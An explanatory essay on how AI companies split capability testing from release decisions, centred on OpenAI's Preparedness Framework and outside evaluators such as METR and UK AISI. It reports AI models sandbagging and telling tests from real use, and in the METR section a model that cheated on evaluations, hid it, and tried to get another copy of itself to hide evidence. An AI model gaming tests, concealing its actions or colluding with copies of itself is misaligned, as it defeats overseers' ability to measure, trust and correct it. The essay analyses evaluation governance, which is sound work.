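# Separating Capability Evaluation from Deployment Decisions in AI Companies

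## What does it mean to separate evaluating a model from deciding to deploy it?

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by guiding a beginner through making a pathogen or by breaking into computer networks. A test of what a model can do is called a capability evaluation. The company then makes a deployment decision, which covers whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. One team can do both jobs, the company can split them between two departments, or it can bring in an outside organisation to do the testing. People who work on AI safety disagree about which arrangement produces trustworthy results.

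Companies already rely on these tests when making release decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone still has to judge how much weight to give a danger that the tests could not rule out, and this may be a tester, an executive, or a committee in between. That judgement has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

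### From test to release

There are six steps from test to release: people design the test, run it, interpret the results, recommend a course of action, decide whether to release the model, and oversee that decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all six. It deals with abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

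Designing an evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how an AI model could help them. The company uses it to set a capability threshold, a level of ability, described in advance, at which it will require stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so evaluators use substitutes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI testing institute (UK AISI), lists the main kinds. Evaluators may ask the model questions and have a second model grade the answers against an expert's guide. They may give it a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Specialists may probe it by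 hand. In an uplift study, the most expensive kind, researchers compare how people perform with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

Running the test involves elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, connects it to the best supporting software available, and tries to approximate what an attacker could get out of it. It still treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, because techniques keep improving. UK AISI also says it has a long way to go before it could claim to draw out close to a model's full ability. The output of this step is raw scores, transcripts and logs, before anyone has interpreted what they mean for risk.

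Interpretation is the step from a test score to a statement about what the model can do and how dangerous that is. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about rescuing failed laboratory procedures. To judge whether a beginner could use that model to make a pathogen, evaluators also need to know how well human experts do on the same questions, whether the questions cover the places where beginners get stuck, and how much written advice helps at a laboratory bench. UK AISI compares models with people or with other models to help interpret results, and warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

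At OpenAI, staff compile the scores, and any observations that should affect how people interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of company leaders from several departments. The SAG makes the threshold determination, which is the formal finding that a model has, has not, or may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI sets certain scores in advance as warning levels, but these don't automatically determine the finding. The SAG also uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", for example about how sound the tests were. If the SAG thinks the evidence is too thin, it can ask for deeper research.

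The SAG then recommends what to do. If the model is over a threshold, the SAG reads a second report, which covers safeguards and estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they are in place. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose other conditions. It also weighs considerations that no capability evaluation measures. It looks at the danger that other companies' models already pose, and it tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

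OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. Either may reject the SAG's advice or decide without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model GPT-6 Astra neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, still gives the SAG and the board committee a role. It also describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from one stage to the next. The stages are research, in which staff train and test the model in isolated computer environments, then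 internal deployment, then external deployment.

External deployment is release to customers or the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues argue that internal deployment is no less important, because the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and companies will have strong reasons to use them for AI research. If they are right, a company that runs its evaluations only before public release will already have decided to deploy the system internally without the results.

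### People, reporting lines, information and authority

A company could draw a line between two of the six steps, such as interpreting and recommending. It also has to choose what the line separates, and there are at least four options.

A company can separate evaluation from deployment decisions by assigning them to different people, so that nobody who tests a model also decides on its release. It can also separate their reporting lines, so that the testers' pay, promotion and budget do not depend on the executive who wants the launch. The two groups can see different information. Evaluators might work without knowing the launch date or the revenue at stake, and decision-makers might receive a two-page summary, the full transcripts, or both. Whether evaluators should interpret their results at all is a separate dispute. The testers' authority can also vary. They may have no say in the decision,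 make the final judgment on whether a model has reached a threshold, or hold a veto over release.

A company can separate one of these and leave the rest joined. At OpenAI, for example, the SAG recommends and the chief executive decides, so authority is divided. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, and the members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. A member who objects to a launch must therefore raise the objection with the people who will decide whether to reappoint them.

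An outside tester can be in nearly the opposite position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, evaluated GPT-6 Astra before its public release. SecureBio's staff do not work for OpenAI or answer to its managers, but they got their access to the model from OpenAI. The two organisations agreed on five business days, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and in the end it had four days. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". This arrangement is about as separate as one could ask in its people and reporting line, but SecureBio still depended on OpenAI for information, because the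 company determined how much it could find out.

"Independent" therefore conveys little until one knows which of the four it refers to.

### The choices inside a score

Evaluators can't avoid this by passing on bare numbers and leaving the judgement to others, because a number already has judgements in it. A clear example from outside safety testing is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation uses it to measure how well AI systems learn something new. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same collection of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with what the foundation calls its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

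A harness is the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use, what information carries over between requests, and what happens when the record of a long task exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. The Standard harness was minimal and the same for every company's models, and with it Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

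OpenAI had explained why this matters some weeks before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on the benchmark's games. Staff looked at the attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. After both settings were changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

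For Astra the harness mattered more than how hard the model was set to think. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. (The two headline scores do not even come from the same level: 62.7% is the result at maximum effort and 99.9% at the setting two steps below.)

The score measures how few moves a player needs relative to a human baseline, not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs of human play that the average tester scored 48%. Because people can solve every game, an executive who saw only the 62.7% figure might conclude that the model still falls well short of a person and that there is time left to prepare, while one who saw only 99.9% might conclude that the model has caught up. Neither conclusion is safe, because both treat 100% as ordinary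 human performance.

Comparisons with older models go wrong in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the improvement was about eightfold rather than nearly thirteenfold. The journalists had the published scores but misread them because the scores had become separated from the conditions under which they were measured.

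Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize explains that one shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. For a test of dangerous abilities, the second is usually closer to what a decision-maker needs, since an attacker will use whatever features are available, and OpenAI's own rules on elicitation call for the best available supporting software. But choosing a harness on these grounds requires a judgment about threats, which somebody has to make before the test produces any results. An evaluator who hands over "only the data" has already made that judgment or left it to the default settings.

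### Too close, or too far away

Choices of this sort are why it matters where evaluators sit. The fear is that evaluators who work alongside the people making the deployment decision will shade their findings towards the answer those colleagues want. They can do this without lying. An evaluator can stop eliciting a day early, pick the harness that gives the more welcome score, or describe an ambiguous result as reassuring, and can defend each choice on technical grounds. Outside organisations face this pressure too. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reports. METR says it takes no other payment from the companies and keeps control of its research methods.

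The fear is that evaluators who are far from the decision will test the wrong thing, or will be right and go unheard. A tester who does not know how a model handles its own reasoning may get a score like Sol's 13.3% and report that the model is weak. UK AISI considers freedom from conflicts of interest one of the main advantages of outside evaluation, but it also says evaluators need regular technical discussions with the company's teams before and during testing. It wants the staff who know the model best to explain how to draw out its abilities, and it wants to see the company's internal results so that it can check its own against them. A report can also arrive too late to change anything, or go to an executive who does not understand technical terms such as "harness".

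The two fears are hard to address separately because talking with a model's developers can correct an evaluator's mistakes but also expose the evaluator to pressure. When OpenAI's staff argued that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was holding their model back, they had a real technical point, but a higher score also suited the company. On a test of dangerous abilities, a high score can mean costly safeguards or a delayed launch, so the same engineers would have a reason to argue the score down. An evaluator cannot tell from the company's interest alone whether an objection is a correction or pressure. The foundation ran Astra both ways and published both results with the test conditions. That took time and access, and SecureBio, with four days, had much less of both.

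## Who evaluates, who interprets and who decides at the leading AI companies?

After a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The question of who tests, interprets and decides falls under risk governance, one of the paper's four headings. Legislators increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements, so outsiders have more reason to read the wording closely.

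Companies borrow from each other's frameworks. OpenAI notes that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which abilities to track. But two companies can require the same report and give it to people with quite different powers, so OpenAI's rules can't be used to determine who can stop a launch at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. They show how one large developer has divided the six steps and how that division has changed since 2023.

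### One group at four of the six steps

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the panel of company leaders that determines whether a model has reached a threshold, starts work well before any test results exist. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the SAG reviews and approves the threat models from which OpenAI derives its thresholds. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

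That second power matters because the framework's coverage depends partly on judgment. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and existing models whose conditions of use change a great deal, for instance because customers may now train them further. Smaller updates count only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model already found to be below the High threshold, the new model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. In unclear cases, the SAG judges whether an increase in ability is large enough to count.

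Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is good at biology. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. They cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The model scores slightly above the warning level, which OpenAI calls the "indicative threshold". The testers put the score in the Capabilities Report and add that some of the questions resemble published exercises, so the model may have memorized the answers.

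The SAG can now accept that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study with human participants, probing by specialists, an assessment by an outside organisation, or anything else it requests. If the score had been below the indicative threshold, the SAG could also have concluded that the model lacks High capability and recommended no further action. OpenAI mentions that option only for models that score below that threshold. Its list of options is open-ended, so the SAG may be free to dismiss a high score too, but the natural reading is that a high score leads either to safeguards or to more research.

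The testers in this example did some interpreting when they warned that the score might be inflated. Version 2 calls for such warnings, but it does not specify whether testers may attend the SAG's discussion, see its draft finding, or attach a dissent if they think the SAG has misread their results. Their influence over the finding depends on what they write in the report and on whether anyone asks them questions afterwards.

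A related difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI suggests finding a way to draw out the hidden ability, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. The second option requires someone to estimate a score that no test produced. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it is still researching. The SAG receives the results and considers whether to recommend changes to company practice.

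Outside experts mostly advise the SAG by invitation. The SAG "may opt" to get independent opinions on the evidence, which it considers alongside other inputs. OpenAI also promises to work with outside evaluators if a suitable one is available, the work is feasible and OpenAI judges that the release warrants deeper testing. OpenAI could therefore meet these commitments and release a model that no outsider has tested.

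Once the SAG finds that a model exceeds a threshold, it considers the safeguards. OpenAI may have already begun building them, since it starts as soon as a model looks likely to exceed the threshold. For each way serious harm could occur, the Safeguards Report describes the protection against it and the evidence that the protection works.

The SAG helps design the evaluation, interprets the results, recommends what to do, and oversees how staff apply the framework. This has an advantage, because people who know exactly why a score worried them are well placed to judge whether a safeguard addresses the worry. But they also know, while they are still deciding whether the model is dangerous, what the company would lose if they found that it was. OpenAI divides the work between the testers and the SAG, and between the SAG and the chief executive, but Version 2 of the framework does not separate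 interpreting the results from recommending what to do.

OpenAI may also adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Testing OpenAI's own model cannot establish what a competitor has released or how an adjustment would affect the overall risk, and version 2 does not name the person or group who would judge these matters. The SAG must consider what other companies have released, so the issue would probably reach it first.

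### The chief executive's final say

The framework describes the SAG as a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced version 2, describes it as a team of "internal safety leaders". A head of product would fit the first description but probably not the second. The framework calls for a diversity of perspectives, but it does not list the members or exclude people responsible for revenue or launch dates.

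Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not say whether the leaders who appoint members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to one-year terms may remove them early. OpenAI expects the chair's role to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so a divided group can still produce a recommendation, and the chair's own view may decide a close case.

OpenAI says the chief executive can decide without the SAG so that the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by never finishing its discussion. That is a reasonable worry in a company that releases models often, but the rule has no stated condition. The chief executive can bypass the SAG even if it has delayed nothing and the matter isn't urgent. Version 2 already has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the SAG reviews a report quickly and its chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response, so the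 chief executive can also speed up the SAG's review without bypassing it.

It is less clear who would find out that the chief executive had overruled the SAG. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so an employee could compare the recommendation with what the company did. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, but this list does not include the SAG's recommendation. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but overruling the SAG would not be a breach, because the framework allows it.

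OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and the committee began with a 90-day review of the company's procedures. *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require the chief executive to notify the committee after overruling the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

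Only the full board can reverse a decision, so a committee member who thought a release was a mistake would have to notice it, get the relevant reports and persuade the other directors, possibly after customers had started using the model. The strength of this check depends on how early and how often the committee asks for reports, which the framework does not specify.

Leadership also provides the resources for putting the framework into practice, including additional work on safeguards. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the proposals then follow the same path as any other decision. The chief executive therefore makes the final decision, subject to the board, on the rules that govern the chief executive's own release decisions.

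### Who runs the tests?

OpenAI's division of roles was fairly clear in December 2023, when it published the first, "beta" version of the framework. This gave the technical work to a named group, the Preparedness team, which carried out research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasts of risk, and reported regularly to the SAG. The team was to consult colleagues in other departments, such as security and policy research, and collect their recommendations. Its reports were to summarise the latest evidence and recommend changes that would help the company plan ahead, so the people who ran the evaluations had an explicit duty to say what they thought the company should do about the results.

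Version 2 names no such team. OpenAI writes that "our team" develops or adopts evaluations, and it does not say who writes the Capabilities Report. The notes on interpretation remain, but the testers' duty to make recommendations does not appear in the same form, and recommending is now the SAG's job. The change may only be one of wording, since nothing in version 2 stops a tester from offering an opinion.

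The missing name became more important in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute between the Financial Times, which reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI, which says that the team remains. Version 2 of the framework doesn't resolve the dispute, because OpenAI could comply with it whether the testers worked in one team or several. If the newspaper is right, some testers may have acquired new managers with new priorities without any change to the framework. Even if OpenAI is right, the team's continued existence depends on a management decision that the framework does not constrain.

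### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. For release decisions, the new document refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making, so the chief executive still decides after advice from the SAG.

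The new document lowers the harm threshold for counting a risk from thousands of people killed or gravely injured to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It sorts capabilities into three tiers, and for cyberattacks and biological weapons the second and third tiers closely follow the definitions of High and Critical.

It also adds two kinds of risk, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI has drawn up tiers for it but regards most of them as exploratory. Harmful manipulation includes election interference and other organised attempts to distort public opinion. OpenAI is still at an early stage in working out how to assess this risk, and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. The usual order therefore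 changes for manipulation, because the chief executive decides before much of the evidence arrives from the people who monitor how customers use the model.

OpenAI is more explicit here than it was in 2025 about what a test result can establish. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't show that it has. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a beginner through the whole process, though one that answers them all may still be of little use in a laboratory. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. It gives this as an example of its caution and doesn't commit to doing the same every time.

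The Frontier Governance Framework also makes it easier to check OpenAI's decisions to accept residual risk. OpenAI promises to document why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An assessor could later see whether any of those conditions had occurred. The document is informed by recommendations from the SAG and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts.

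OpenAI also has new overseers in the European Union. Its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is the formal provider of its most capable models there, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI does not say that they can reverse a decision. It is unclear whether they could hold back a model that OpenAI's chief executive had decided to release.

The SAG, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, several other senior officers and the executive leadership may all propose changes to this framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. This procedure is more definite than the one for amending the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI makes most of its decisions about dangerous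 abilities.

### The rewrite that began in August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) lists the changes in safety practice that OpenAI announced on 18 August, along with its plan to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. The company was adding monitoring throughout development, introducing safeguards earlier, and using more computing power to study how its systems reason. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. None of the changes that Axios lists affects who sits on the SAG, who interprets test results or who makes the final decision.

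In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It also said it would halt further development of a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, before OpenAI had completed that update, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra met the cybersecurity threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. The announcement linked to the 2025 version of the framework and had its own section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI had paused much of its work on Astra in August, but it was still working out what to require of a Critical model when it already had one.

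OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November. It has described parts of the approach in separate posts, which move the point of decision earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

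In its 18 November post on the safety reviews between stages, OpenAI says that it evaluates the model and its safeguards together, and asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. Besides capability scores, it considers how far monitors can follow the model's reasoning, how well the model is contained and how reliably it behaves. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their own training environment, so some of the testers are now AI systems.

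More stages mean more decisions, and the post is vague about who makes them. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee. Under Version 2, the SAG had to review every release the framework covered. The looser wording may just reflect the number of decisions, since a panel of senior leaders can hardly examine every training run. It could also mean that staff below the SAG now make some judgments the SAG used to make. Only the finished framework, or a record of which decisions the SAG reviewed, would show which explanation is right.

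OpenAI has paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is some evidence that the process can slow the company down, but such a delay would be equally consistent with an influential SAG and with a chief executive who had already decided to wait.

The table compares version 2's division of the work with what OpenAI has said or done since.

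| Step | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Developments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test | Staff develop or adopt evaluations; the SAG approves the threat models | The Frontier Governance Framework adds loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Run the test | OpenAI staff, with no team named; outside evaluators if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists; in November four outside organisations began assessments inside the company |
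| Interpret the results | Testers add notes to the Capabilities Report; the SAG makes the threshold determination | OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG |
| Recommend | The SAG | OpenAI also wants safety documentation before frontier training continues |
| Decide | The chief executive or a delegate, who may act without the SAG | The Frontier Governance Framework keeps this arrangement and adds a written justification for accepting residual risk |
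| Oversee | The Safety and Security Committee reviews; the board can reverse | The Irish subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk in the EU |

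## Should evaluators interpret their results or hand over the raw data?

Suppose a team tests a new model on ten practice computer networks, and the model breaks into six of them. The team could pass on the score, the transcripts and a description of the set-up, and let somebody else work out what they mean. It could also interpret the results, for instance by saying the model would help a moderately skilled attacker against a small company but probably not against a bank. Or it could interpret the results and also recommend that the AI company not release the model until its monitoring can catch such attacks.

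### The case for each position

The main argument for handing over only the raw data is that a summary can hide inconvenient results. In 2025 Anthropic published its tests of Claude Opus 4. For one set of three simulated networks, it wrote only that the model "achieved generally higher performance" than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman noted that Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three networks, so Opus 4 must have done very well. Anyone with the score would have seen this immediately.

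Full results also let readers reach a different conclusion from the evaluators. They may find that the model failed a task only because it put its answer in the wrong format, which a real attacker would quickly fix. And evaluators who give no opinion can stay out of the dispute over the release. Once a launch depends on whether they write "limited" or "concerning", executives have a reason to argue with them about the word, and whoever loses has a reason to accuse them of biasing the test.

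But evaluators know a lot that isn't in the data, such as which tasks have bugs, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, and what they had no time to test. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. A decision-maker who sees a column of low scores may not realise that they all come from the same area.

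A reader also needs a threat model, which UK AISI calls a risk model. Without one, it says, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". Building one often requires highly sensitive information about who might attack and how. This is a reason to have someone interpret the results, though not always the person who ran the test, since a security agency may know more about attackers than a software engineer.

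In practice, few people could check the raw results. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was called until February 2025, said that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate its tests, and that it aimed to publish only a selection of its results. Transcripts from a biology test may contain instructions that the company is trying to keep from the public. Inside a company, an executive who receives thousands of pages of transcripts will ask someone to summarise them, and that person will interpret the results with less knowledge of the test than the evaluators had. Handing raw results to executives resembles what intelligence officials call stovepiping, a practice that became notorious before the Iraq war.

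The middle position, in which evaluators interpret their results but don't recommend a decision, divides the work according to who knows what. Evaluators understand the test, but a release decision also depends on things their tests don't measure, such as how well the safeguards work and how much the model would benefit users. An evaluator who recommends a release has to guess about these things or rely on what the company says. The recommendation also gives the executive someone to blame if the release goes badly.

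Interpreting a result can come close to recommending a decision, however. If a company has promised not to release a model above a certain threshold without strong safeguards, an evaluator who says the model is above it has more or less said what the company must do.

People who want evaluators to make recommendations can argue that if a finding has consequences, the evaluators should spell them out, because a cautiously worded finding is easy to disregard. An executive can read "we could not rule out meaningful help to novices" as permission to go ahead, but would have to overrule "do not release this yet" on the record. A recommendation also commits evaluators to a position, whereas someone who only lists concerns can claim to have been right whatever happens.

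The danger is that evaluators who have to give a verdict may start with the verdict. Someone who already thinks that a release should go ahead may read an ambiguous score in that light, and an outside evaluator who often recommends delay may find that companies become slower to share their next model. (Economists have built models of advisers who have a stake in the decision, and the answer depends a good deal on what the adviser stands to gain.)

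### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published its evaluation in June 2026. The raw result was three numbers, the largest more than twenty times the smallest.

METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not describe how long a model can keep running. To calculate it, METR estimates how long skilled people take over a collection of software tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The chance of success usually falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

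Sol often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In some attempts, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests for its final answer. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

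The model's horizon therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a decision-maker might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is no stronger than some that are already in use, so the current precautions will do |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model can do nearly two weeks of skilled work, so the company needs stronger precautions |
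| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model can do projects of almost seven working weeks and may soon automate AI research |

The first figure follows METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures. It put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This method may underestimate a model that stole the answer but could have done the work honestly. Counting the attempts as successes may overestimate it, because finding a flaw in a test is a worrying skill but not the one the task was supposed to measure.

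Throwing the attempts out left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depended too heavily on how METR detected and scored the cheating, and the highest figure was far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have changed all three figures.

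Handing over the results alone would have worked poorly for this test. If METR had reported only the figure from its standard method, a decision-maker would have seen 11.3 hours, with an interval that looked reasonable, and had no reason to doubt it. If METR had sent all three figures without comment, the decision-maker would have known that something was wrong but not which figure to believe. The most useful part of METR's report was its interpretation that nobody should rely on any of the three.

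METR went on to judge how dangerous the model was, but it had to use other evidence, namely further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. Based on this evidence, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. It concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

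Seven months earlier, METR's measurement had supported its judgement more clearly. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement". With Sol, the judgement rested partly on scores from the model's developer and partly on a trend, which is least helpful for spotting a model that departs from it. METR may well have been right about Sol, but readers could not check this from its figures.

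METR's interpretation of Sol's misbehaviour is even harder to reach from raw results. The model cheated openly and also concealed what it had done, and OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A reader with only the list of incidents would probably find it alarming. METR found it partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and shared the incidents, which suggested that it would also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

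This argument is intelligent but open to dispute. The incidents that OpenAI caught are not evidence of how many it missed. And if finding many incidents is reassuring and finding few is worrying, it is hard to say what would count as bad news. METR answers that one would have to examine the company's monitoring, which an ordinary pre-release test cannot do. Because METR published its reasoning, critics can at least see which step to challenge.

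METR published that reasoning with OpenAI's permission. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would only check for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Handing over raw results would not have avoided this problem, because transcripts and internal scores are more confidential than a sentence about what they mean.

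### Do outside evaluators recommend for or against release?

METR gave its view of Sol's abilities and related it to one of OpenAI's thresholds, but did not say whether OpenAI should release the model. This fits METR's stated purpose of publishing its research and assessments "so that the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions". In the Sol report, METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

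UK AISI was more explicit in 2024, when it wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that it was "not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose models it tests. It said that it was not a regulator and called its work a "secondary check". Later that year it said that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to work as a certificate. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now says on its website that its access to companies lets it "support their safety-related decisions", which sounds closer to giving advice but still leaves the decisions with the companies.

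The two organisations do recommend changes to tests and safeguards, where they have clear expertise, but they don't recommend whether to release a model. UK AISI gives companies feedback on weaknesses in their safeguards so that they can fix them. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2025 it published its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and what OpenAI had done in response. OpenAI says that outside assessors are well placed to review its methods and evidence. UK AISI's public statements also don't rule out telling a company privately that it is worried about a model.

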